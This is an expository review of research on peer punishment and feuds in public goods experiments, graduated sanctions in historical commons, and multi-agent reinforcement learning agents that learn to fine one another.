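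Some players postponed their revenge. After the first game they could guess that the fifth punishment stage would be the last, and in each of the next two games about ten of the 96 players spent heavily in that stage, averaging €0.85 to €0.91 each. Much of this spending was retaliation for fines they had received in the first three stages. By waiting, they left the target no time to respond. Denant-Boemont and colleagues saw a similar increase in the last of their five stages.

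Despite this, the share of players who contributed rose from 48% in the first game to 66% in the second and 72% in the third. Fehl and colleagues attribute the rise to the early fines on free riders. That is plausible, but they ran no version without punishment or without retaliation, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise the fines caused.

The rise in cooperation did not make the players better off. They took home €13.41 on average, but would have kept €20 if nobody had contributed or punished. At the observed rates of contribution, cooperation added about €1.10 per player over the three games, while fines and the cost of imposing them took away about €7.70. Players who took part in feuds averaged €10.44, compared with €17.05 for those who never did.

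### Why pairs feuded less

Fehl and colleagues also had 42 students play five prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and followed by five punishment stages. They counted only 12 feuds, and three of the seven sessions had none. One reason is that players had less to punish, since about 78% of them cooperated in the first game and the share never fell below that.

Players in a group may also have felt more entitled to punish because they could compare the target with other members, which players in a pair could not do. After the first stage, a player was more likely to fine someone when the other two members of the group had contributed. Price may have mattered too, since a player in a pair could not impose a small fine and had to either spend €0.50 to remove €1.50 or do nothing.

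Fehl and colleagues add that in a pair, defecting is a better way to punish, because it hurts only the offender. This is true of repeated games, but their players played only one game with each partner, so they had no later round in which to defect. The explanation can apply here only if people brought with them a habit, formed in ordinary life, of withdrawing cooperation.

Part of the difference comes from counting feuds per group. A group of four contains six pairs, any of which can start a feud, so one feud per group and game means about 0.16 per pair, compared with 0.11 in the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs in the prisoner's dilemma did feud less, but the gap per pair is much smaller than the gap in totals. Because every fine was large, punishment still left these players with €15.40 on average, again well below the €20 they had started with.

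### Returning more than one received

People may escalate a conflict even when they try not to. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, asked six pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's fingers. A motor first pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons. Participants were told to press exactly as hard as they had just been pressed, and neither knew that the other had the same instruction. The force grew by an average of 38% a turn. After eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons, to almost fourteen times its starting level.

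The researchers then tested 12 people alone to find out why. These participants pressed too hard when they tried to reproduce a force by pressing on their own finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control a motor that did the pressing. The brain probably predicts the sensations that its own movements will cause and partly cancels them, which makes a force feel weaker to the person producing it.

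Later studies qualify this finding. *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* (2016) tested stronger forces and found that they levelled off. Most partners who could see each other pressed less hard than partners with a curtain between them. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) confirms that people overshoot when they press directly but not when they set the force with a joystick or slider.

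Paying tokens to fine someone is more like moving a slider than pressing a finger, and players see the exact size of each fine, so the sensory explanation doesn't account for feuds in public goods games. Players might still misjudge how harmful or how justified a fine was, but the finger experiment did not measure that kind of error. Even direct retaliation does not always escalate. In *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict* (2024), couples played a game in which they chose how strong a blast of noise to give each other. Partners closely matched each other's blasts, but the blasts did not get stronger during the game.

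### Stating the rule and explaining oneself

If unjustified fines start more feuds, feuds should also be more common when people disagree about what counts as a breach. In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) gave players different benefits from the public good to create this disagreement. One player could then think everyone should contribute the same amount, while another thought those who benefited more should contribute more. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud when more than one contribution rule was plausible.

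Telling people what the rule is might therefore help. Andrighetto and colleagues tested this with 192 students in fixed groups of four, with 12 groups playing each version of the game. Players could punish and counter-punish only in rounds 11 to 20 of the 30. In some versions, a player could state how much people should contribute and give one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. In others, anyone who fined another player in the counter-punishment stage had to send that player a message.

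| Messages in rounds 11–20 | Contribution, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Stating the norm | 11.1 | 15.0 | 8.1 |
| Explaining counter-punishment | 8.2 | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| Both | 9.2 | 14.1 | 8.5 |

Either kind of message raised contributions by about half over the version without messages, and combining the two raised them no further. The groups that could state the norm were by chance already contributing more before the messages began, so the table somewhat overstates that effect. The groups that had to explain counter-punishment started slightly below the groups without messages, which makes their result more convincing. Earnings also rose, from 22.6 tokens a round without messages to between 25.7 and 26.6 with them.

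The evidence that the messages prevented revenge is weaker. Players fined each other about as much in the first punishment stage whether or not they could send messages. Counter-punishment was lower with messages in only some of the statistical models. Many players also asked for higher contributions in the message meant to explain a counter-fine. The messages may have helped mainly by letting players agree on how much to contribute, which fits the strong effect of communication in the 360-condition study.

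Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, examined what teammates say to each other before they retaliate. Their 336 students played 15 rounds, some alone and others in teams of three that chatted for a minute before each decision. Two coders classified the reasons given in the teams' chats. Teams punished mainly because others had contributed little and because they were angry about it. The only coded reason that significantly predicted counter-punishment was an emotional reaction to being fined.

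The option to punish did not significantly raise contributions, either for individuals or for teams whose members could talk to each other. Players who had fined low contributors lost an average of 1.9 points to counter-punishment, and those who had fined higher contributors lost 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The chat records contain only what people chose to tell their teammates, so some calculation may be missing from them. But if anger drives most counter-punishment, talking to allies may do less to restrain it than hearing from the person who imposed the fine.

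Kamei and Tabero found that people retaliate about equally against both sorts of punisher, while Fehl and colleagues found that justified fines led to fewer feuds. These findings seem to conflict, but the two studies define a justified fine differently. Kamei and Tabero count any fine on a player who contributed less than the group average, even if the punisher contributed little too. Fehl and colleagues count such a fine as justified only if the punisher had contributed. People may accept a fine from a contributor but resent the same fine from a fellow free rider.

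### Why the studies disagree

These experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of any one result.

| Study | Rounds with punishment, same group | Can players identify one another in later rounds? | Punishment stages per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikiforakis | 1 or 10 | No | 2 | Less punishment, low contributions |
| Denant-Boemont and colleagues | 20 | No | 1, 2 or 5 | Revenge lowers contributions |
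| Nikiforakis and Engelmann | 10 | In one version | Open-ended | Few feuds, falling cooperation |
| Fehl and colleagues (groups) | 1 | No | 5 | Many feuds, rising cooperation |
| Engelmann and Nikiforakis | 30 | In the open-ended version | 1 or open-ended | High contributions, a few long feuds |
| Andrighetto and colleagues | 10 | Yes | 2 | Messages raise contributions |
| Kamei and Tabero | 15 | No | 2 | No significant gain |

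The size of the possible revenge probably explains much of the difference in how often people feuded. Fehl and colleagues capped each fine, and their players knew they would never meet the same opponent in a later game, so a feud could be expensive but had to end with the game. Nikiforakis and Engelmann let players spend all their remaining earnings on a single fine, which gave potential punishers more reason to hold back. By Fehl and colleagues' count, there were 0.03 feuds per group per round in that experiment, compared with about one in the capped experiment.

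Players with fixed identities can take revenge in a later round, even if the current one has no counter-punishment stage. This helps explain why Andrighetto and colleagues found almost no difference between their groups, which had a counter-punishment stage, and earlier groups that had only a single punishment stage. Without messages, players contributed 10.0 tokens with the extra stage and 10.7 without it. Players in both experiments kept their identifying numbers, so those in the earlier one could already fine their punisher in the next round. The comparison shows that a separate counter-punishment stage adds little when people can retaliate anyway, but it doesn't show that counter-punishment is harmless.

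Longer games give groups more time to benefit from cooperation and to pursue grudges. Cooperation fell over ten rounds in Nikiforakis and Engelmann's experiment but held up over 30 in the later one, although players could identify each other in both. Length may not explain the difference, because punishment was also stronger in the later experiment, where each token spent removed three tokens instead of two. Nobody has yet varied length, identities and messages together in an experiment that allows open-ended retaliation.

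## Graduated sanctions in real communities and in tests of severity

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, examined communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries. It is hard to keep people out of these common-pool resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others, so taking too much is a form of free riding. In the communities that lasted, rule-breakers usually faced a small penalty at first and larger ones for serious or repeated breaches. Ostrom made graduated sanctions the fifth of eight "design principles" that these communities had in common. Unlike most laboratory participants, their members knew one another, could talk, and expected to keep sharing the resource for the rest of their lives.

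### What a breach cost

Ostrom describes three Japanese villages that Margaret McKean studied. The villagers opened their mountain commons only on set days, and most villages hired "detectives" who patrolled daily on horseback in pairs. A detective who caught an occasional intruder could demand cash or sake and keep it. The intruder also lost the illegal harvest and had to pay the village to get back any tools and horses. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how readily the offender made amends. The written codes also took past behaviour into account, and the worst offenders faced ostracism or banishment.

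Villages could take people's reasons for breaking a rule into account when setting a penalty. A detective in the village of Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables before the official opening day. They believed the headman had set the date too late to save the crop. The village still fined them, but they paid the fine as a donation to the school.

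In Castellón, in eastern Spain, farmers took turns drawing water from shared canals. The books record 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486, in a town of about 1,000 households. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and other farmers brought the rest. The rules allowed high fines, but officials charged a few pennies at most and varied the amount with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. The official in charge kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser got the other third, so both had a financial incentive to enforce the rules.

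Ostrom estimates that the farmers had about 25,000 chances a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 cases, or 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate was only about 3%. About two-thirds of those fined in a year appear in the book once. Mild fines therefore seem compatible with high compliance. But Ostrom describes fines that varied with the gravity and circumstances of the offence, and does not report that they rose with the number of earlier offences, so Castellón is better evidence for small, roughly proportional fines than for escalating ones.

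### Why a small penalty might be enough

A few pennies would hardly deter a purely selfish farmer whose crop was dying. Ostrom's explanation relies on what the political scientist Margaret Levi called quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people willingly follow a rule as long as they believe that most others do, and they know that offenders risk punishment. A small penalty stops the breach. The offender, and neighbours who hear about the case, learn that guards are catching people, which suggests that others are complying too. The person who checks finds out whether others are following the rule, which is useful even when nobody has broken it. This private benefit reduces second-order free riding.

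A heavy first fine would often fall on someone who normally complies but made a mistake or faced an emergency. Ostrom expects such fines to cause resentment and make future compliance less likely. An emergency becomes a less plausible excuse with each repeated offence, so a penalty that rises each time is heaviest for habitual offenders, and guards don't have to judge every excuse correctly. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of the theory, also credits graduated sanctions with tolerating mistakes and false accusations better than permanent retaliation does.

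Communities also adjusted how closely they watched for violations. During the depression of the 1930s, inspectors in one Japanese village kept quiet about widespread illegal cutting because they sympathised with the offenders and thought the problem was temporary. When a drought hit another village, the temptation to break the dikes was so strong, even for the guards, that all the adult men patrolled together every night. Ostrom describes this extra monitoring but doesn't mention larger fines. It is hard to credit the size of the penalties with keeping order when the chance of getting caught was so high.

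### How often communities graduated their penalties

In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) tested Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions against centuries of written rules from 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Only 42% of the Dutch rules and 45% of the Spanish ones came with a penalty, compared with 79% in England. Graduated sanctions were rare in all three countries, at 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and none in England. Spanish commons more often varied the penalty with the offender's status or the circumstances, for example by charging more for an offence at night.

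The graduated penalties that did exist were quite precise.

| Dutch common and offence | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exel, 1621: keeping too many sheep | 6 stuivers per extra sheep | 12 stuivers per extra sheep | A penalty to be determined |
| Coevorden, 1617: grazing unbranded animals | 1 daalder | 1 daalder more if not branded within eight days | Loss of the animals |
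| Raalterwoold, 1806: collecting manure | 2 gulden | 6 gulden | 12 gulden, and again each time after that |

The rule in Exel scaled the fine to both the size of the offence and the number of repetitions. A century earlier, in 1704, Raalterwoold had also addressed second-order free riding by making officials who failed to report certain offences pay four times the offender's fine.

De Moor and colleagues suggest that commoners who made their own rules, as in the Netherlands and Spain, felt more responsible for them and needed fewer penalties than English commoners under manor courts. This is plausible, but with seven to ten commons per country, many other differences could explain the gap. Written rules may also understate how often people graduated penalties in practice. Castellón's fines look high if we read only its rules, and informal warnings for first offences leave no written record.

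Ostrom drew her principles from communities that had lasted, and De Moor and colleagues set out to include only commons at least 180 years old. If commons that collapsed had graduated their fines just as often, finding graduated fines in the surviving ones would not be evidence that they help commons survive. Ostrom also examines failed and fragile cases, but these generally lacked several of her principles at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of graduated sanctions.

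### Whether people pay to punish outside the laboratory

In Ostrom's cases the people who punished often profited from it, whereas players in experiments give up tokens to fine strangers. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, bases a general objection on this difference. Guala accepts that experiments measure a real willingness to punish but denies that costly punishment by individuals maintains cooperation outside the laboratory.

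The evidence comes largely from anthropologists' accounts of small societies without central authority. People there respond to most breaches with ridicule, gossip, reproach or ostracism, which demand little of the punisher. Violence is common, but most of it results from sexual conflict. In Polly Wiessner's study of the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, punishment sometimes had bad consequences for the punisher, but never in cases about sharing or economic free riding. People mostly ignored those who shirked. Coalitions usually carried out political killings, such as that of a bullying chief. Guala thinks individual violence threatens cooperation because it leads to feuds. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, for example, fights between two men tended to escalate and split the group unless elders could contain them.

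One reply is that effective threats are seldom carried out, so rare punishment may still matter. This is true in theory, but it makes the importance of punishment hard to test by observation. Mathew and Boyd (2011) offer a more direct reply in *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare*. They studied 88 raids by the Turkana, East African herders without a central government, and found that communities beat or fined warriors who deserted or acted like cowards. These sanctions were substantial, but the community imposed them collectively, which fits Guala's view that lasting punishment is usually coordinated.

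Experiments on unsuspecting strangers test individual punishment more directly. In *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012), Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had people litter or block the way on escalators in the main subway station in Athens. Some passengers confronted the violators, though they could expect never to meet them again, but most did nothing. In a 2014 field experiment, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach found that strangers also punish violators by refusing to help them, and confront them less when they have this option. So people enforce norms at some personal risk, though mostly with words or by withholding a favour.

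Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, found that strangers were no more likely to confront violators or refuse to help them when the violation was worse. People did, however, worry more about counter-punishment for more serious violations. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, fines rose steadily with the shortfall in a player's contribution, but the players were anonymous and punishing a worse offender was no more dangerous. If serious offenders are also the most frightening, individuals may punish too little in the cases where proportional punishment would be most severe. A community can avoid this by having guards punish offenders or by punishing them as a group.

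### Experiments with sanctions and communication

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied the problem of the commons in the laboratory. Players in groups of eight repeatedly decided how much to invest in a shared resource whose returns fell with heavier use. The table shows each group's earnings from the resource as a share of the maximum possible, in games where players had enough money to overuse it badly.

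| What players could do | Before fines and their costs | After fines and their costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk repeatedly, but not fine | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once and adopt their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without communication reduced overuse but cost more than they saved. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose to allow fines did best, and rarely needed them. Groups that talked but decided against fines earned only 56%, although the groups that wanted fines may have been more committed from the start. The experiment is strong evidence that communication helps and suggestive evidence that legitimacy does. It doesn't test proportionality, because no version compared graduated penalties with flat ones.

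Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared graduated sanctions, where the penalty depended on the offender's history, with sanctions that were strict from the start. They also varied whether players chose the type of sanction or had it imposed on them. Graduated sanctions led to more cooperation in the long term, and the results partly supported letting players choose.

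This is the most direct support for Ostrom's fifth principle, since all the groups had sanctions and only the type differed. But graduation makes the first penalties milder and later ones larger, and a comparison with strict sanctions can't by itself show which change helps. A third version with consistently mild penalties would separate the two. The experiment also concerns repeated offences, so it provides little evidence on whether a fine should grow with the amount taken. In Shimao and Nakamaru's simulations, by contrast, strict fines did better for fixed neighbours, but the simulated players could not resent a harsh first fine or regard it as illegitimate.

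Graduated sanctions also have to be predictable to work as a warning. *The cost of noise* (2021) reports experiments in which partly random punishment failed to sustain cooperation. The Castellón officials' discretion may have worked because farmers could see why fines differed.

### When a larger fine helped

*If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) tested severity alone. It used the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. The 320 students played 25 rounds in groups of five, and each student's choice applied to all four others. In each pairing, two cooperators got 1 unit each and two defectors got nothing. If only one cooperated, the defector got 1 + r and the cooperator 1 − r, so a higher r gave students more reason to defect.

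In some sessions, cooperators could pay 1 unit to have every defector in the group fined either 2 or 4 units. Adding up the four pairings shows how much a player could gain, before any fine, by defecting.

| Other players who cooperate | Gain from defecting when r = 0.2 | Gain from defecting when r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

When cooperating cost little, a fine of 2 was more than anyone could gain by defecting. Players cooperated about 77% of the time with either fine, and the larger one only lowered the average payoff from about 3.5 to 3.2 units a round. When cooperating cost a lot, a fine of 2 was too small to deter a player whose group contained three or four other cooperators. It raised cooperation somewhat but lowered the average payoff from about 1.9 units to 1.5. A fine of 4 exceeded any possible gain from defecting.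 The most common number of cooperators in a group was one without fines, two with the small fine and three with the large one. With the large fine, the gains from extra cooperation exceeded the losses from punishment.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that large fines may have a paralysing psychological effect. A simpler explanation, based on the payoffs, is that a fine has to exceed the gain from defecting, and making it larger achieves nothing more. The experiment therefore supports setting the fine according to that gain. It doesn't show that penalties should start small, because every defector in a session faced the same fine whatever their record, and all offences were the same size.

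## Reinforcement learners that can fine one another

A reinforcement learner has to learn for itself both that free riding brings fines and that imposing fines can be worth the cost. The second is so hard to learn that in every successful simulation below, the researchers either reward agents for punishing or program them to do it.

### Why learners seldom discover useful punishment

In Q-learning, a common method, an agent keeps an estimate of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. After acting, it moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of its best next action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random.

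Suppose Q-learners play the four-player public goods game used earlier. A lone free rider earns 44 tokens, each player earns 32 when everyone contributes, and the smallest fine that deters free riding costs the punisher 5 tokens and takes 15 from the free rider. If the free rider considers only the current round and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new payoff, one fine lowers its estimate for free riding from 44 to 42.5. It takes 16 fines in a row to bring the estimate below 32. A lone punisher would spend 80 tokens before seeing any benefit, and would then need ten rounds to recover them.

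An agent that punishes only when it tries actions at random will not deter free riding. If it fines the free rider once in a hundred rounds, the free rider loses an average of 0.15 tokens a round, compared with the 12 it gains by free riding. Random fines also hit contributors as often as free riders, so they give nobody a reason to contribute.

Even if the free rider starts contributing, the punisher may wrongly attribute its higher rewards to not punishing, because they arrive in rounds when there is nobody to punish. The other two contributors get the same higher rewards without having given up any reward to fine the free rider. Some studies of reciprocating learners avoid part of this difficulty by using only two agents. For example, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) covers only two-player games, where an agent always knows whose defection it is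 responding to.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, show how much the effect of punishment depends on the punisher's immediate reward. They had five agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Each agent used separate neural networks to choose partners, play the game and decide whether to punish. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 units and the target's by 3, but an agent that punished a defector also received a bounty.

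When the bounty was 7 units, an agent that punished a defector lost a net 3 units. No population learned to punish, and all of them ended in defection. When the bounty was 12, the punisher gained a net 2 units, and every population learned to cooperate. In some populations, agents could choose partners by reputation, which they gained by punishing defectors and lost by punishing cooperators. Reputation can give players a private reason to punish in evolutionary models, but here it did not make up for a net loss of 3 units. The researchers tried only two bounties, so a smaller loss might have given a different result.

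### Agents that earn a reward for punishing

The idea of a bounty came from an earlier simulation in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020). Agents moved around a grid and ate berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous. The poison took effect only after 100 steps and then reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point, so the agents could hardly work out which kind was poisonous.

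In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate it change colour. Any agent could fire a beam that took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the agent it hit. If the target had broken the taboo, the shooter received the 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The detectives in Ostrom's Japanese villages had a similar incentive.

The agents first stopped shooting others that had done nothing wrong, then became better at hitting offenders, and only after that began to avoid the taboo berry. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison.

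Other populations had a second taboo against a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a silly rule. These populations ate the poisonous berry less, and once they had learned to punish accurately they continued to do so, whereas some populations with a single taboo went back to shooting innocent agents. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the same team attributes the benefit to practice, because a second rule gives agents more offences to learn enforcement from. But the silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, and enforcing it continued to use up points.

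The simulation provides little evidence about cooperation. Berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it, so individual and group interests did not conflict, as Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) object in a preprint of their study. In their own simulations, they added bounties to a dilemma where those interests do conflict, and compared direct punishment, where an agent can punish its partner, with third-party punishment, where an outsider judges the pair.

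| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Punishment of cooperators at the end | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | High | Almost none | Highest |
| An outsider | Higher | Some | Lower |
| Both | Highest | Some, with twice as many opportunities | Lowest |

The populations that cooperated most therefore had the lowest payoffs. With the larger bounty, punishing a defector reduced the group's total payoff by a net 1 unit, while punishing a cooperator reduced it by 13, so a few mistaken punishments could outweigh the gains from much more cooperation.

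Practice again seems to explain the difference. Under direct punishment, agents at first often punished cooperators, and defection remained common, so they had many chances to learn that punishment was worthwhile only against defectors. Cooperation rose sharply after about 350 episodes, and by episode 475 punishment had become rarer than in any other population. Under third-party punishment, cooperation rose so early that, in Dasgupta and Musolesi's view, agents met too few defectors to learn whom to punish.

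Under direct punishment, agents cooperated even more when they could choose their partners. When they couldn't choose, cooperation rose and fell slightly in later episodes, apparently because agents punished less when defection was rare, which made defection more attractive.

When Dasgupta and Musolesi let agents see reputations while deciding whether to punish, defection spread, whereas punishment based only on the latest round supported cooperation. This doesn't show that graduated sanctions, which depend on an offender's record, fail among learners. The reputation score combined an agent's whole history of cooperating and punishing in one number, so agents could not use it to count offences. The bounties also came from outside the population and always went to the right agents, so the definition of an offence was built into the environment.

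### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the fixed list of offences. In their Classifier Norm Model, all agents can see a record of when one agent could have punished another and whether it did. Each agent trains a network on this record to predict whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The agent then receives an internal reward for punishing when the network predicts disapproval, and an internal penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't.

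The researchers tested the model in two games where agents had to share work and agree on which work to do. In one, berries grew faster if most of them were the same colour. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, but all would rather eat than plant. In the other, agents had to clean up one of two kinds of pollution before apples would grow, and dividing the cleaning equally between the two achieved nothing.

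Agents with the classifier agreed on a colour or a kind of pollution more often than ordinary learners, and earned more even after subtracting the losses from being punished. The number of punishments stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished rather than from punishing less.

Some populations settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early in training and to punish those who didn't, the classifier learned this pattern and the internal reward reinforced it. This illustrates Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour.

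The norm also depended on the researchers stopping the classifier's training after 50 million steps. When training continued, the group's reward rose quickly and then collapsed. Vinitsky and colleagues aren't sure why. The classifier may have lost the ability to recognise an offence that no longer occurred, or it may have learned to treat accidental punishment of cooperators as acceptable. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners, but less well than agents with the full public record.

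The games contained a simple graduated sanction. The first hit froze an agent for 25 steps and marked it. A second hit while the mark lasted removed the agent for 25 steps and deducted 10 points. The mark faded after 50 steps without a hit. Every version of the experiment used this penalty, so the results can't show whether graduating the penalty helped.

### When a weak fine is worse than none

In the simulations so far, agents decided whether to punish. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, instead made punishment automatic and varied its size and cost. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators got 1 unit each and two defectors got nothing. If only one cooperated, the defector got 1.1 and the cooperator lost 0.1. In each round, every cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing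 all its defecting neighbours.

Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) explains that Q-learners can sustain cooperation if they change their estimates slowly and give enough weight to future rewards. The agents on this grid did both, so their cooperation is less surprising than it would be among players who copy whoever earns most.

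Larger fines raised cooperation smoothly when punishing took little from the punisher's own payoff. When it took 0.4 units per defector, small fines almost eliminated cooperation, which stayed near zero with a fine of 0.62 but was high at 0.63. With fines below that threshold, the agents cooperated far less than they would have without punishment.

Only cooperators give up some of their payoff to punish others, so an agent can avoid that loss by defecting. If an agent adds up its payoffs from its four games, defecting gains it 0.4 units a round before any fines. With a fine of 0.63, a defector surrounded by four cooperators can expect to lose 4 × 0.2 × 0.63, or about 0.5, so it would do better to cooperate. If only two neighbours cooperate, the expected fine falls to about 0.25, and defecting also saves the agent the 0.16 it could expect to lose by punishing the other two. The same fine therefore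 deters defection in a cooperative neighbourhood but not in a less cooperative one. The agents also considered future rewards, so they learned to cooperate in somewhat less cooperative neighbourhoods than this calculation suggests.

A population's history can therefore determine whether it cooperates. Zhao and colleagues set the fine at 1 unit, gradually raised the cost of punishing and then lowered it again. At some costs, cooperation was high on the way up but almost absent on the way down, an effect called hysteresis. At those costs, two populations with identical rules could also end up in opposite states, depending on whether small clusters of cooperators survived long enough to grow.

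In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with students, a fine that was too small wasted money but still raised cooperation somewhat. The simulated agents fared worse because they couldn't cooperate without also having to punish. If they could have refused to punish, they might have kept cooperating, but the fines might then have disappeared.

### A fine that depends on harm and past success

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) combines a scaled fine with a rule for stopping punishment that doesn't work. An agent using the method, APC, deals with every other agent in three steps.

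1. It scores how harmful the other agent's action was. Beforehand, it trains a network to pick the actions by which the other agent would reduce its own reward most. The network gives every possible action a probability, and more harmful actions get higher ones. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.
2. It scales the fine to the score. The most harmful action brings the full fine, and another defection brings a fraction equal to its score divided by the highest score. The punisher's cost shrinks by the same fraction.
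3. It decides whether to punish at all. It divides the past into periods and checks how often the other agent defected in each. Punishment failed in a period if defections were not rare and had either not fallen since the previous period or stayed close to their long-run average. The chance of punishing is 1 minus the share of periods in which punishment failed, so after six failures in ten periods it is 40%.

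Tang and colleagues calculated how large the fine must be in a public goods game with five players, each of whom has 1 unit to contribute. The pool is multiplied by 3 and shared equally, so a player who contributes gets back 3/5, or 0.6. Withholding the unit therefore gains 0.4. If each of the other four players imposes a fine of δ, withholding stops paying when

4δ > 0.4, which means δ > 0.1.

This assumes that all four agents always punish. A lone punisher would have to impose a fine of more than 0.4. The cost of punishing does not affect the calculation, because an agent incurs it whether or not it contributes.

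In simulations, agents needed a larger fine than this theoretical minimum, especially when punishing had a high cost. They all cooperated at a fine of 0.3 or more, at every punishment cost tested. At a fine of 0.2, they all cooperated only if punishing cost no more than 0.4. Even a fine of 0.2 takes 0.8 from a free rider when all four impose it, twice what the free rider gains.

Tang and colleagues also tried four games in which agents move around a grid. They made the punisher lose as much reward as the agent it fined, and they chose the size of the fine by hand to offset the likely gain from defecting.

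| Game | Agents | What counts as defecting | Full fine from each punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Taking the other's coin, which gains 1 point and costs the other 2 | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Leaving others to clear snow, which costs the clearer 4 and gives everyone 6 | 2.1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | Hunting a hare alone for 1 point instead of joining a hunt worth 10 | 0.4 |
| Foraging | 12 | Taking a forbidden berry worth 4, which permanently lowers common berries from 3 points to 1 | 0.7 |

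APC achieved the highest collective reward in all four environments. Tang and colleagues compared it with ordinary independent learners and with several more elaborate methods, including one that anticipates how its opponent will learn. They gave these agents punishment as an extra action, but the agents mostly failed to learn how to use it effectively. The closest competitor, D3C, lets agents mix their rewards. It learned to cooperate more slowly than APC in the Coin Game and did worse than ordinary learners in Foraging.

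Two other methods gave agents an internal reward for punishing, and both went wrong. In the Coin Game, agents using CNM, apparently a version of the Classifier Norm Model, punished every action and never learned to collect coins. In the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, the internal reward distracted LPOLA agents so much that they did worse than ordinary learners. Such a reward gives agents a reason to take on the burden of punishing, but it can also make punishment more attractive than the cooperation it should protect.

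### Whether scaling the fine made a difference

To find out which parts of APC mattered, Tang and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one part at a time and retraining the agents. In one version, they replaced the scoring network with an untrained one, so the fines had no sensible relation to harm. In the other, agents punished every defection they detected instead of giving up when punishment failed. The table shows the total reward from each game, not counting fines or the cost of imposing them.

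| Game | Full method | Untrained scoring network | Always punishes defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.628 | 0.010 | 24.617 |
| Snowdrift | 119.618 | 31.804 | 119.458 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 0.014 | 18.959 |
| Foraging | 439.283 | 60.645 | 438.760 |

Recognising defections was essential, while reducing punishment after failures changed the reward by less than 0.2%. The agents in these tests all learned to avoid fines, so they seldom had to punish anyone. The reward measure also leaves out fines and their costs, so it would not have reflected any savings on punishment. In separate tests against programs that always defected, the full method punished less and less, while the version without the third step kept punishing at a high rate.

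Both versions kept the scaled fine, so this result is not evidence that proportional punishment is unnecessary. Tang and colleagues never tested a flat fine with a trained scoring network, which would show whether proportionality helped. In their basic public goods game, players contribute either everything or nothing, so every defector receives the full fine and the scaling has no effect.

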